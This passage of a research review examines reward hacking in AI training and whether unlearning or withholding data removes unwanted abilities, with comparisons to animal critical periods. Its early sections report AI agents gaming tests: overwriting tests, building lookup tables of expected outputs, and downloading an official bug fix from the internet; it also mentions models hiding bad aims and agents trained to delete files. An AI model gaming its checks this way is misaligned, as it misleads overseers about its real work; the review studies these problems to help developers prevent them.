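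Researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests at all costs, and it hacked 28% of the time. They collected only its honest answers, checked them by hand, and trained the model on them with the instruction removed. The model then hacked more than it had before training, even on the same kind of problems. It hacked almost as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on nothing but hacks. When the researchers used the same prompt for generation and training, training on the honest answers reduced hacking.

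The likely reason is that the instruction had changed how the model reasoned. The reasoning in half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them. In some, the model considered adding a special case and then decided against it. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the attention to the tests. Because the prompt used in training left out the instruction, the model learned to reason this way by default.

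Subliminal learning could be part of the explanation, since the model was learning from its own output. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, but the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answers, so both explanations may be partly right. One reader suggested that the filter might have favoured problems where hacking was unnatural. This is less likely because the researchers drew ten answers for each problem and could often find an honest one even when hacking was tempting.

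They don't think this is why the leading models hack, because developers don't normally remove an instruction in this way. But the experiment supports Turner's account of reward. A detector that checks only the final answer can classify every answer correctly and still let through the reasoning that leads to hacking.

### Delaying the hack

Developers who can neither close a loophole nor reliably detect its use may still be able to finish training before hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, most with the test-overwriting loophole, and found that the onset varied widely with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

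The simulator gives each problem a probability for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws some answers at random and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, using data from real runs on how success on one problem affects the others. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of about 11%, compared with about 24% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model.

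The researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings of the same problems, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four orderings that were more obvious choices. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began.

Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to hacking sooner. This is consistent with the finding that easier problems reduce hacking, because putting them first concentrates the hard problems at the end, when honest solutions are rare and compete little with hacks.

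Lyu and colleagues found an even sharper effect of difficulty, since hacking took off only on hard problems. Their training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, the strength of the update for an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The judge at first accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a strength of about 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, which gives 0.7. A successful hack therefore changed the model more than twice as much on the hard problems, where few other answers succeeded.

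Hacking also began earlier in Deng and colleagues' experiments when the model generated more answers per problem. If a model overwrites the tests 0.09% of the time, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1.4% in 16 answers and 5.6% in 64. Developers generate many answers per problem to help a model discover rare correct solutions, but this also makes it more likely to discover rare hacks.

None of these measures removes the reward for hacking. A better ordering helps only if developers stop training in time, and they need a detector to know when to stop.

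### How developers hunt for loopholes

Many developers try to close loopholes as they find them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this over many rounds in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings with rules for areas such as finance and health care, and rewarded a model for plans that scored well under those rules. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued training. The model kept finding new loopholes, which became harder to detect.

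In 32 of the settings, the researchers had restored real regulations to their form before officials closed known loopholes. The model rediscovered about 61% of these loopholes. A copy given the same growing list of rules but with frozen parameters found about 43%, so training contributed to the search. However, the reward scheme gave a bonus for beating the best score so far, which strongly encouraged the model to look for new loopholes. Ordinary training may produce less persistent searching.

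Reports from developers describe similar problems. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training teams of cooperating agents in 147 environments and making 305 fixes to 114 of them. Sixty environments had been revealing some form of the answer, most often in the feedback to the agents. In one group of tasks, agents had to repair a bug in an old version of a program, but the program's stored history included the official repair. After the researchers removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repair from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

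Another task was to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run. One agent made a table of the correct outputs for the known test programs. The environment already changed the names and spacing in these programs to defeat such tables, but the agent's table ignored both and matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. The researchers conclude that developers should "close the property, not the symptom", which here means generating new test programs every time so that a table of old answers can't work. This blocks a whole class of routes, including ones that no agent has tried yet.

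Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company searched for loopholes and closed them before training. It removed leftover files and later program versions that could reveal solutions, and restricted network access. A separate agent then tried to cheat in every environment. The agent found many ways to cheat that the developers had never seen in training, and the developers repeated the clean-up and the search until it found no more. Xiaomi also supplemented an earlier training stage with examples in which the model recognized and corrected its own faulty reasoning.

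Xiaomi expected the model to find more shortcuts as it improved, so it also audited the model's work during training. When a grader confirmed that an attempt at a programming task was a hack, the attempt received zero reward but stayed in the update, so this was a penalty rather than screening. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. With about 25,000 attempts per step, that could still be several hundred hacks per step, and the figure excludes hacks the grader missed. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, a similar count would have shown no hacking while the model was cheating in a quarter of its answers.

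Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

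## Unlearning compared with never having learned

Developers who find an unwanted habit in a finished model may try unlearning, which takes much less compute than retraining without the responsible data. If an unlearned model were like one that had never had the habit, withholding the data would be unnecessary. Most of the evidence concerns knowledge and skills, and it suggests that the two kinds of model can be very different even when they behave alike.

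### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods use one set of examples to forget and another to retain. Lee and colleagues tried three common methods on small models, to make one model forget Korean but keep English, and another forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The simplest method, gradient difference, minimizes

loss = −L(forget) + L(retain)

where L is the model's ordinary prediction error. The minus sign makes the model worse on the examples to forget. Maximum entropy instead trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on those examples. Both methods work on the model's outputs. Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on its internal activity. It pushes the activity in a random direction on the examples to forget and holds it close to its original value on the rest.

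These methods are quick and appear to work. Ten training steps with maximum entropy cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

### Abilities that come back

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper", a small change to how a model uses an ability it still has. They trained a small model to count the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting.

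They also ran a relearning test with a proper control. They pretrained models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and trained them in several ways to stop writing twists. They then trained these models to write twists again, along with a control model pretrained without any twists. The table compares the control with one model that wrote twists at the same rate before this retraining.

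| Steps of retraining | Trained to stop writing twists | Never pretrained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% of stories | 12% of stories |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the researchers probably judged only about 16 stories at each point. But all six models that had once written twists were ahead of the control after 30 steps and again after 300. The experiment also shows that withholding may achieve little when it starts late. Models that were simply trained further on stories without twists still put a twist in 44% or 69% of their stories, depending on the learning rate.

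*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if nobody could tell from the final parameters whether the training data gave the year as 1948 or 1949.

An ordinary relearning test can't show whether unlearning removed a model's knowledge, because the test teaches the model the same facts again. Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the model could answer reliably only if it still had the knowledge. For all three unlearning methods they tried, it was at least 88% as accurate as a model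 given the same retraining without any unlearning.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the same measure was below 35%, while guessing among four options would give at least 25%. A habit from fine-tuning might therefore be easier to erase than one from pretraining, though Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

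In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored performance almost completely by training the model on unrelated data, which can't have taught it the missing facts.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on small datasets can still quickly recover knowledge that a model has unlearned. One explanation it discusses is that a standard method leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the parameters is enough to undo the unlearning.

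Some evidence suggests that unlearning can last. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by a fine-tuning attack. The attack did not restore what the models had forgotten before their error on other material rose by 0.1%, and it usually reversed only what they forgot after that. However, every run faced the same attack, and Lee and colleagues found that methods that resist some attacks tend to fail against others.

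Tests of outputs alone can be badly misleading. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models invented facts, made them unlearn the facts, and compared them with models that had never seen them. Some unlearned models closely matched the comparison models on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, however, their error on the facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than the comparison models', which corresponds to probabilities about 17 times as high. Yang and Yeung also built a model that had forgotten nothing but subtracted 10 from the score of each forbidden answer. It passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

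### Same outputs, different histories

Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if unlearning made a model's outputs match perfectly. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the teacher, on the English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the teacher's outputs on text in both languages. One student started as a copy of the model that knew Korean, and the other started with random parameters. Training minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

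D = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero only if the two agree on every token, and it fell close to zero for both students.

The researchers then trained the teacher and both students on about 8 million tokens of Korean, over 500 steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from whichever rate brought back the most Korean. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random parameters was about as slow as the teacher. An experiment on multiplication and division with 300-million-parameter models gave the same result. The retraining was a severe test, since even the arithmetic teacher, which had never been trained on either operation, reached about 50%.

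The student with random parameters makes the experiment convincing because it differed from the other student only in its starting parameters. Both learned from the same teacher on the same data, including the Korean text, so the data can't explain the difference in speed. The other student's parameters still carried the effects of its earlier training, even though its outputs no longer showed them.

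A network with only two parameters illustrates how this is possible. Let a be how strongly the network detects a pattern and b how strongly the detection affects its output, so that the output is ab. One network has learned the pattern and then had it suppressed, which left a = 1 and b = 0. Another has never learned it and has a = 0.1 and b = 0. Both give an output of 0. Now train both towards an output of 1 by reducing half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. Each step changes the parameters by

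Δa = 0.1 · (1 − ab) · b

Δb = 0.1 · (1 − ab) · a

After one step, the suppressed network outputs 0.1 and the other outputs 0.001. The suppressed network passes 0.5 after 6 steps, and the other takes 31. More suppression wouldn't help, because once b is zero the output is 0 and further suppression doesn't change a.

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that networks don't store each ability separately. He says the same parameters support many behaviours, so removing one ability completely means rebuilding much of the network, and he doubts that any method can do this with little compute. The results on unlearning without disruption are the main reason to think he may be wrong.

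### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A network that starts with random parameters and is trained to imitate another model learns only from that model's outputs, which in the two-parameter example contain no information about a. Lee and colleagues therefore made a model unlearn an ability and then trained a new network to imitate the unlearned model, a method called distillation. The new networks relearned the ability much more slowly than the models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The researchers needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. Developers can also use this method after a problem appears, without predicting which data will cause it.

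Distillation works less well when the unlearned model still shows too much of the capability. After RMU, the arithmetic model still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% after maximum entropy, and the RMU model's student was less resistant to relearning. In a post about the work, the researchers also report that they made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, but its student still relearned quickly.

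Removing the unwanted text from the distillation data does not replace unlearning, because a teacher's probabilities contain information that the text doesn't. For example, a company might have data centres in two cities, one of them secret. Even if a developer removes every sentence about the secret one, a sentence about the other remains. A teacher that knows about both will give both cities a high probability where that sentence names the city, and the student will learn about both. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, a student trained on filtered text did well on the withheld material, which is a clear case of rerouting. Filtering worked better for Korean, which rarely appears in the same contexts as English.

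Training a new network costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the unlearned model's parameters θ with

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old parameters is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of the performance worth keeping. In the two-parameter example, the damage would shrink a.

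UNDO at its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. Fabien Roger, who had helped devise the test with unrelated facts, found this underwhelming. He had hoped for nearly full resistance with 1% of the computation used in retraining, but getting even half that resistance took about 30%.

The method was also hard to apply to an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. The model scored 55% on the MMLU exam before damage and 49% after damage and repair with α = 0.25. With α = 0.6, the value that worked well in the smaller models, the score fell to 25%, no better than guessing. The lighter damage made relearning slower, but the overall trade-off was no better than with other methods. The researchers had only enough computation to repair the model with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its original training data, and they expect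 developers with more computation to do better.

Bruce Lee speculates that distillation could also help with a model that behaves well while hiding bad aims, because a new student would learn only the good behavior its teacher shows. This would work only if the teacher's outputs contained no trace of those aims. But the agents trained to delete files passed on some of their destructiveness to students through records that looked harmless, even when the students came from a different model family.

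### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

If erasing knowledge is hard because it is spread through the network, developers could try to control where it is stored. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced a way to do this called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for unwanted knowledge, for example one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters. While training on some of the text labelled as safe, they temporarily set the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text updates the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

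The method is similar to the one that removes reward hacks from a network after reinforcement learning, and it has the same advantage when labels are incomplete. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter with the same labels would have let all of it into the training data. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly updated the reserved parameters, probably because they already handled Spanish. The leakage into the other parameters also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whereas filters may need to become more accurate with size.

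The researchers then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They also applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a fully trained model.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
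|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 |

Selective Gradient Masking was as resistant to relearning as the strict filter but kept more knowledge of related subjects. It also slowed learning of other subjects, which was equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the computation. This lower general performance may explain some of the resistance. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that it matched Selective Gradient Masking on other subjects, the difference between the two disappeared in the later part of relearning. With perfect labels, the method only comes close to plain filtering, so it is mainly useful when labels are unreliable.

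### Training against the unwanted text

In the discussion of distillation, Roger suggested unlearning during pretraining instead of afterwards. Another participant recalled that this was thought to harm a model's general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi tested the idea with a method called DETER. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to make the most medical part of the removed text less probable.

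Researchers measured how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to the filtered models after pretraining.

| Parameters | Filter alone | Filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
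| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The largest model needed about 20 times as many tokens to learn with DETER as with filtering alone. Relearning tests usually measure whether earlier experience speeds up learning, but here it slowed learning down. DETER therefore does more than withhold experiences, just as a penalty for reward hacking does more than screening.

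The method seems to do more than hide what the model has learned. In one version, the ordinary steps and the negative steps shared the running statistics that the optimizer uses to set the size and direction of each update. For a 224-million-parameter model, this raised the error on medical text three times as much as keeping the statistics separate. But nearly all of the extra error vanished within the first few steps of relearning, and the model needed fewer tokens to catch up than the one with separate statistics. A model's error on the unwanted material is therefore a poor guide to how hard that material will be to relearn.

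Starting the negative steps 60% of the way through pretraining gave more resistance than starting the same number of steps at the beginning. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so negative steps damage features it needs elsewhere. Starting early became more attractive in larger models, where it preserved other knowledge better and lost only about 15% of the resistance.

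The protection is still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. With longer retraining, DETER's advantage over filtering individual medical words also disappeared on medical exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting and tested only medical knowledge. General performance hardly fell, but performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell more. A habit such as flattery overlaps with politeness and praise at least as closely as medicine does with biology, so training against examples of it could do more damage to behaviour developers want to keep.

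## Animals, children and networks deprived of an early experience

Rathi and Radford's filter worked much less well when it started partway through pretraining, so the timing of a missed experience can matter a great deal. Biologists have studied this for much longer than AI researchers, by keeping a young animal from some experience, restoring that experience later, and seeing what the animal can still learn. They have often found a critical period, a stretch of early life when missing the experience does lasting harm. But unlike a newly created network, an animal has a brain that evolution has already shaped, so some behaviours may need little or no teaching.

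### Isolated from what?

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, used what he called the deprivation experiment to find out which behaviours are innate. The experimenter withholds from a young animal "information concerning certain well-defined givens of its natural environment", as Lorenz put it in 1965 (quoted in Senchuk, *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*). For example, the stickleback, a small fish, fights red-bellied rivals. A researcher raises one without letting it see a red belly on another fish, then shows it a red-bellied rival or dummy. If it fights in the usual way, Lorenz would conclude that it has innate information about its rivals.

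The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected to this kind of reasoning in 1953. An animal raised away from its own kind still has its body, its cage and everything it does there, and any of these might help the behaviour to develop. Lehrman therefore wanted researchers to ask what they had isolated the animal from. Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026) repeat the point in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, noting that the laboratory and the animal itself are environments too. A deprivation experiment can rule out only the experience that the researcher removed. Lorenz nevertheless never gave up his sharp division between innate and learned behaviour, according to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*.

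Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments on mallard ducklings, which Grossi and colleagues describe, show why the objection matters. A mother mallard uses a call to lead her ducklings out of the nest. Newly hatched ducklings strongly prefer this call to those of other species, even if they were incubated in isolation and have never heard their mother. Lorenz's test would count this preference as innate, but Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start calling before they hatch, so even an isolated duckling hears its own calls. When he prevented the embryos from making any sound, the preference disappeared.

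The necessary experience was quite specific in both sound and timing. Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, reports that the embryo has to hear its own kind of contact call at four notes per second. Gottlieb (1987), in *Development of species identification in ducklings. XIII*, puts the critical period at 48 hours, from the morning of day 24 of embryonic development to the morning of day 26.

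When Gottlieb played silenced embryos the maternal call of a chicken or a wood duck, they preferred that call after hatching. They were most susceptible for about 18 hours within the critical period. Ducklings that had heard the normal contact call did not come to prefer another species' call. Hearing their own calls therefore both supported the usual preference and kept another from replacing it. Removing an experience can allow such a replacement by leaving a learner more open to whatever it meets next.

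Like Gottlieb, Moore found an influence that nobody had looked for. Grossi and colleagues describe Moore's finding that testosterone in the urine of male rat pups makes their mothers lick them more, and that the licking itself contributes to the pups' mating behaviour as adults. Biologists used to think that early testosterone organized the brain circuits for mating in male rats without help from experience.

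The inherited brain still matters. In an experiment described in *When sounds come alive*, researchers transplanted developing neural tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, and the resulting chicks began to prefer quail calls. The preference came with the tissue, although the tissue may still need ordinary stimulation to develop it. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* reports that embryos of several bird species respond more strongly to calls of their own species. This evidence is weaker because, as with Gottlieb's ducklings, the response may depend on what the embryos had already heard.

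### Absent, but easy to teach

In the 1980s, the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied rhesus monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and showed little fear of snakes. Most of these monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching wild-reared monkeys react to them with alarm. The researchers then edited videotapes so that the frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers. Monkeys that watched these tapes did not learn to fear flowers.

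Keeping the laboratory monkeys away from snakes had prevented the fear but had not removed their readiness to learn it. This counts as prevention under the relearning test, because they had no old fear to recover and learned as any inexperienced monkey would. But this prevention is fragile, since inexperienced monkeys learn the fear easily.

Other missing behaviours are harder to supply. The regent honeyeater is a critically endangered Australian songbird, and young males learn their song from older ones. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026) reports that only two males in a zoo population, both from the wild, sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains. In the first year of the experiment, no young bird learned it from recordings or from a live tutor housed with a large group of juveniles. After the keepers changed the arrangements, 32 males,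 42% of those in the zoo, sang songs statistically indistinguishable from the wild ones. The birds had been able to learn the song, but only from the right kind of exposure.

### A song that returns over generations

The best example of rerouting in animals comes from *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (Fehér, Wang and colleagues, 2009). Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males. According to *Statistical learning in songbirds*, they practise from about day 30 to day 90 and keep the same song for life from about day 100. Fehér and colleagues had 17 males raised by their mothers alone from day 7, then isolated each one completely from day 30 until at least day 120. They still sang, but their songs were noisy and irregular, with some syllables stretched out or stuttered.

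The researchers then housed 13 young males one at a time with an isolated bird as their only tutor. The pupils usually copied all of his syllables and invented none. They reproduced the length of syllables shorter than about 230 milliseconds almost exactly but shortened longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupils used it less than he did. These changes made their songs more like those of wild birds, which they had never heard.

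Some of these pupils became tutors in turn, and the researchers continued the chain for up to five generations. They combined each set of measurements into a single score that separates isolated birds' songs from ordinary ones. The last column shows the share of the original difference that had disappeared by the later generations.

| What the score measures | Isolated birds | First pupils | Later generations | Ordinary birds | Difference closed |
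|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine structure of the sounds | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 | 75% |
| How long a sound stays the same | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 | 77% |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 | 44% |

Most of the change came in the first generation. The later generations included only eight birds, and they differed clearly from the first pupils on just one of the three scores. But a small colony that the researchers founded with one isolated male and three females also moved towards ordinary song within a few generations.

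Fehér and colleagues explain the return with a simple model. Leaving out random variation, let P(n) be the song score in generation n, c the share of it that pupils copy, and k a contribution from the pupils themselves that doesn't depend on the tutor. Then

P(n + 1) = k + c · P(n)

If c is less than 1, the score settles at P* = k / (1 − c). Substituting k = (1 − c) · P* gives

P(n + 1) − P* = c · (P(n) − P*)

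so the distance from P* shrinks by the factor c in every generation. If c were 0.5, only a sixteenth of it would remain after four generations. If c were 1 and k were 0, copying errors would accumulate and the song would drift without limit. The researchers estimated c at 0.86 from the first pupils, which implies a slow approach, but that estimate rests on only 13 birds.

The finch pupils' inherited way of copying supplied the information missing from their tutor's song. This differs from the rerouting in language models that learn a missing construction from related sentences, because filtering the finches' input could not have removed their inherited way of copying.

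Fehér and colleagues compare their birds to deaf children in Managua, Nicaragua, who developed their own sign language. Even a single deaf child whose hearing parents don't sign will often invent gestures, called home signs, and combine them in regular ways. So children bring something to language that doesn't depend on hearing or seeing one. But what they can create alone doesn't fully substitute for exposure to a language. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, note that deaf people who learn their first language late provide strong evidence of a critical period.

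### An eye closed too long

Some missing experiences do permanent damage. In the 1960s, the neuroscientists Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens and opened it months later. Hardly any cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, then responded to that eye. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) summarizes later experiments of this kind. The longer an eye had stayed closed from birth, the less sharply the kitten could see with it. In another experiment, researchers closed one eye for only 10 to 12 days, and the harm depended strongly on the kitten's age at the time.

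This goes beyond prevention, since the kittens were less able to learn than newborns that had never seen anything. The main reason seems to be competition between the eyes, in which the open eye takes over connections that the two would normally share. Raising kittens in complete darkness can lengthen the critical period and make the harm less severe than when only one eye is closed.

Children with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, face a similar problem. Surgeons can replace the lens, but how well the child then sees depends on when the cataract began and how long it lasted. However, the critical period does not close completely. In India, Project Prakash has treated older children and adults who were born with cataracts. Many have learned to recognize objects by sight, although their vision usually remains blurred.

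### Networks trained on blurred images

Achille and colleagues tested whether a learner without a biological timetable could also have a critical period. They trained networks to classify small photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles. They first blurred the images to imitate a cataract, shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again. Then they trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), as many as a network trained only on sharp images received.

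Networks that saw blurred images for more than 40 to 60 epochs never caught up, and the worst affected made three times as many errors. When the blurring lasted only 40 epochs but started at different points in training, it did the most harm if it began around epoch 30. Blurring that began late had little or no effect.

The kind of deficit mattered as much as its timing. Neither turning all the images upside down nor shuffling the category names did lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, much as darkness does less harm to kittens. The network learned nothing about photographs from noise, but learned from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail.

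The researchers explain this through Fisher information, a measure of how much each parameter matters to the network's output. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the network's output probabilities shift by about

δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix and the shift is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that Lee and colleagues used to match a student to its teacher. The total information rose quickly early in training and then fell, and networks were most vulnerable to blurring when it was high. In a normal network, the middle layers, which combine small details, held most of the information. Networks trained on blurred images came to depend on the top layers instead. If sharp images arrived early enough, the balance shifted back, but later it stayed almost fixed.

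Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, imitated an eye problem more closely. They sent the left and right parts of each image through separate pathways that joined later in the network. A temporary deficit again did permanent harm, and the harm was greater in deeper networks.

However, a network's critical period may depend largely on how its developers set up the training. In the original experiments, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, usually shrank as training went on. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the main result, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to sharp images. This removed most of the lasting harm, and it completely removed a related handicap in networks first trained on only 1,000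 images.

Achille and colleagues found a critical period even with a constant learning rate, but the rate was low. A higher rate seems to let the network leave a poor arrangement that a low rate can't undo. The remedy worked less well when Pawlak corrupted only certain categories of image. The network still confused those categories with others more easily, which a good overall score could hide.

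### Do language models have a critical period?

People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who move abroad rarely forget their first. Constantinescu and colleagues tested whether language models show the same two effects. They trained some small models on German or Finnish, then on an equal amount of English. They trained others by alternating between English and one of those languages from the start.

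If language models had a critical period, the models that met English late should have been worse at it. They were as good or slightly better, even when the researchers trained them on the first language for eight times as long. They also lost nearly all of their ability in the first language once English replaced it, as adults do not. The researchers could produce both human effects only by adding a penalty partway through training:

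loss = L(English) + λ · R

L is the ordinary prediction error, R grows as the model changes parameters that mattered for the first language, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model retained its first language but remained poor at English no matter how long it trained.

So a critical period is not an inevitable result of learning. The experiment doesn't establish what causes one in people, and it covers only second languages. A model already trained on German has most of what it needs for English, while a deaf child who has not been exposed to any language has much less to build on. Sam and colleagues' results also count against a general critical period, since starting the safety material late did not harm their models.

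Studies of children adopted from abroad test what remains of an early experience. Some Korean-born adoptees in France didn't recognize Korean at all, although they had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. But other Korean adoptees relearned the sounds of Korean faster than people who had never heard it. This advantage didn't extend to grammar.

*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) points out that text models are an imperfect comparison because infants first encounter language as speech. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated adoption with speech recognition models. They trained a model on German recordings, then switched abruptly to French until it was about as good at French as a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). Its German seemed to be gone. When the researchers connected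 it to the original German decoder, the part that writes out the words, it predicted the next piece of text correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the audio was shuffled, so the decoder was just guessing from the preceding text.

The researchers then trained each model on German. The model originally trained on German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than one previously trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than one that had started with English. Most of the advantage therefore came from the earlier training on German specifically, rather than from training on any earlier language. It depended mainly on the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, which process sounds before the model can identify them as speech sounds. Replacing these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing later layers did.

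Savings of 14% are small compared with those after unlearning. After unlearning with RMU, for example, Shilov and colleagues' model relearned biology with savings of about 85% compared with a weakly filtered model. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but long training on something else probably overwrites more than a brief attempt at suppression. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers keep their traces because everything above depends on them, whereas training can change the higher layers with little disruption.

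### An ability that a model can no longer learn

One experiment on language models did resemble closing an animal's eye. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), the independent researcher Lei Dong studied a basic copying skill in small models from the Pythia family. When a passage repeats, the model finds its first occurrence and predicts that the same words will follow. Dong withheld repeated passages for various periods while the models trained on plain text, then added them to the training data.

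| Steps on plain text first | Further steps needed to learn the skill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | Not learned within 4,400 |

Before the models encountered the new task, their attention heads, which select the earlier words to use, became more specialized in particular patterns. Few were then available to learn the task. The models also kept getting better at predicting text, so the usual measure of progress didn't reveal the problem.

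This is the strongest prevention in any of the language model experiments, because a model that had missed the experience became harder to teach than a new one. But it was easy to reverse. Dong restored the ability to learn in all six attempts by resetting only the parameters that control which parts of the text the heads attend to. Resetting those that control what the heads pass on had no effect. Increasing the share of repeated passages also worked, once they made up slightly over 70% of the data.

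The effect was also weaker in larger models. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, lost the ability to learn the skill after about 3,200 steps. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could still learn it after 6,000 and 8,000 steps. Dong studied skills that need several parts to work together before any of them is useful, so a habit that a model can learn gradually may not become unlearnable in this way.

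### Where evolution has no counterpart

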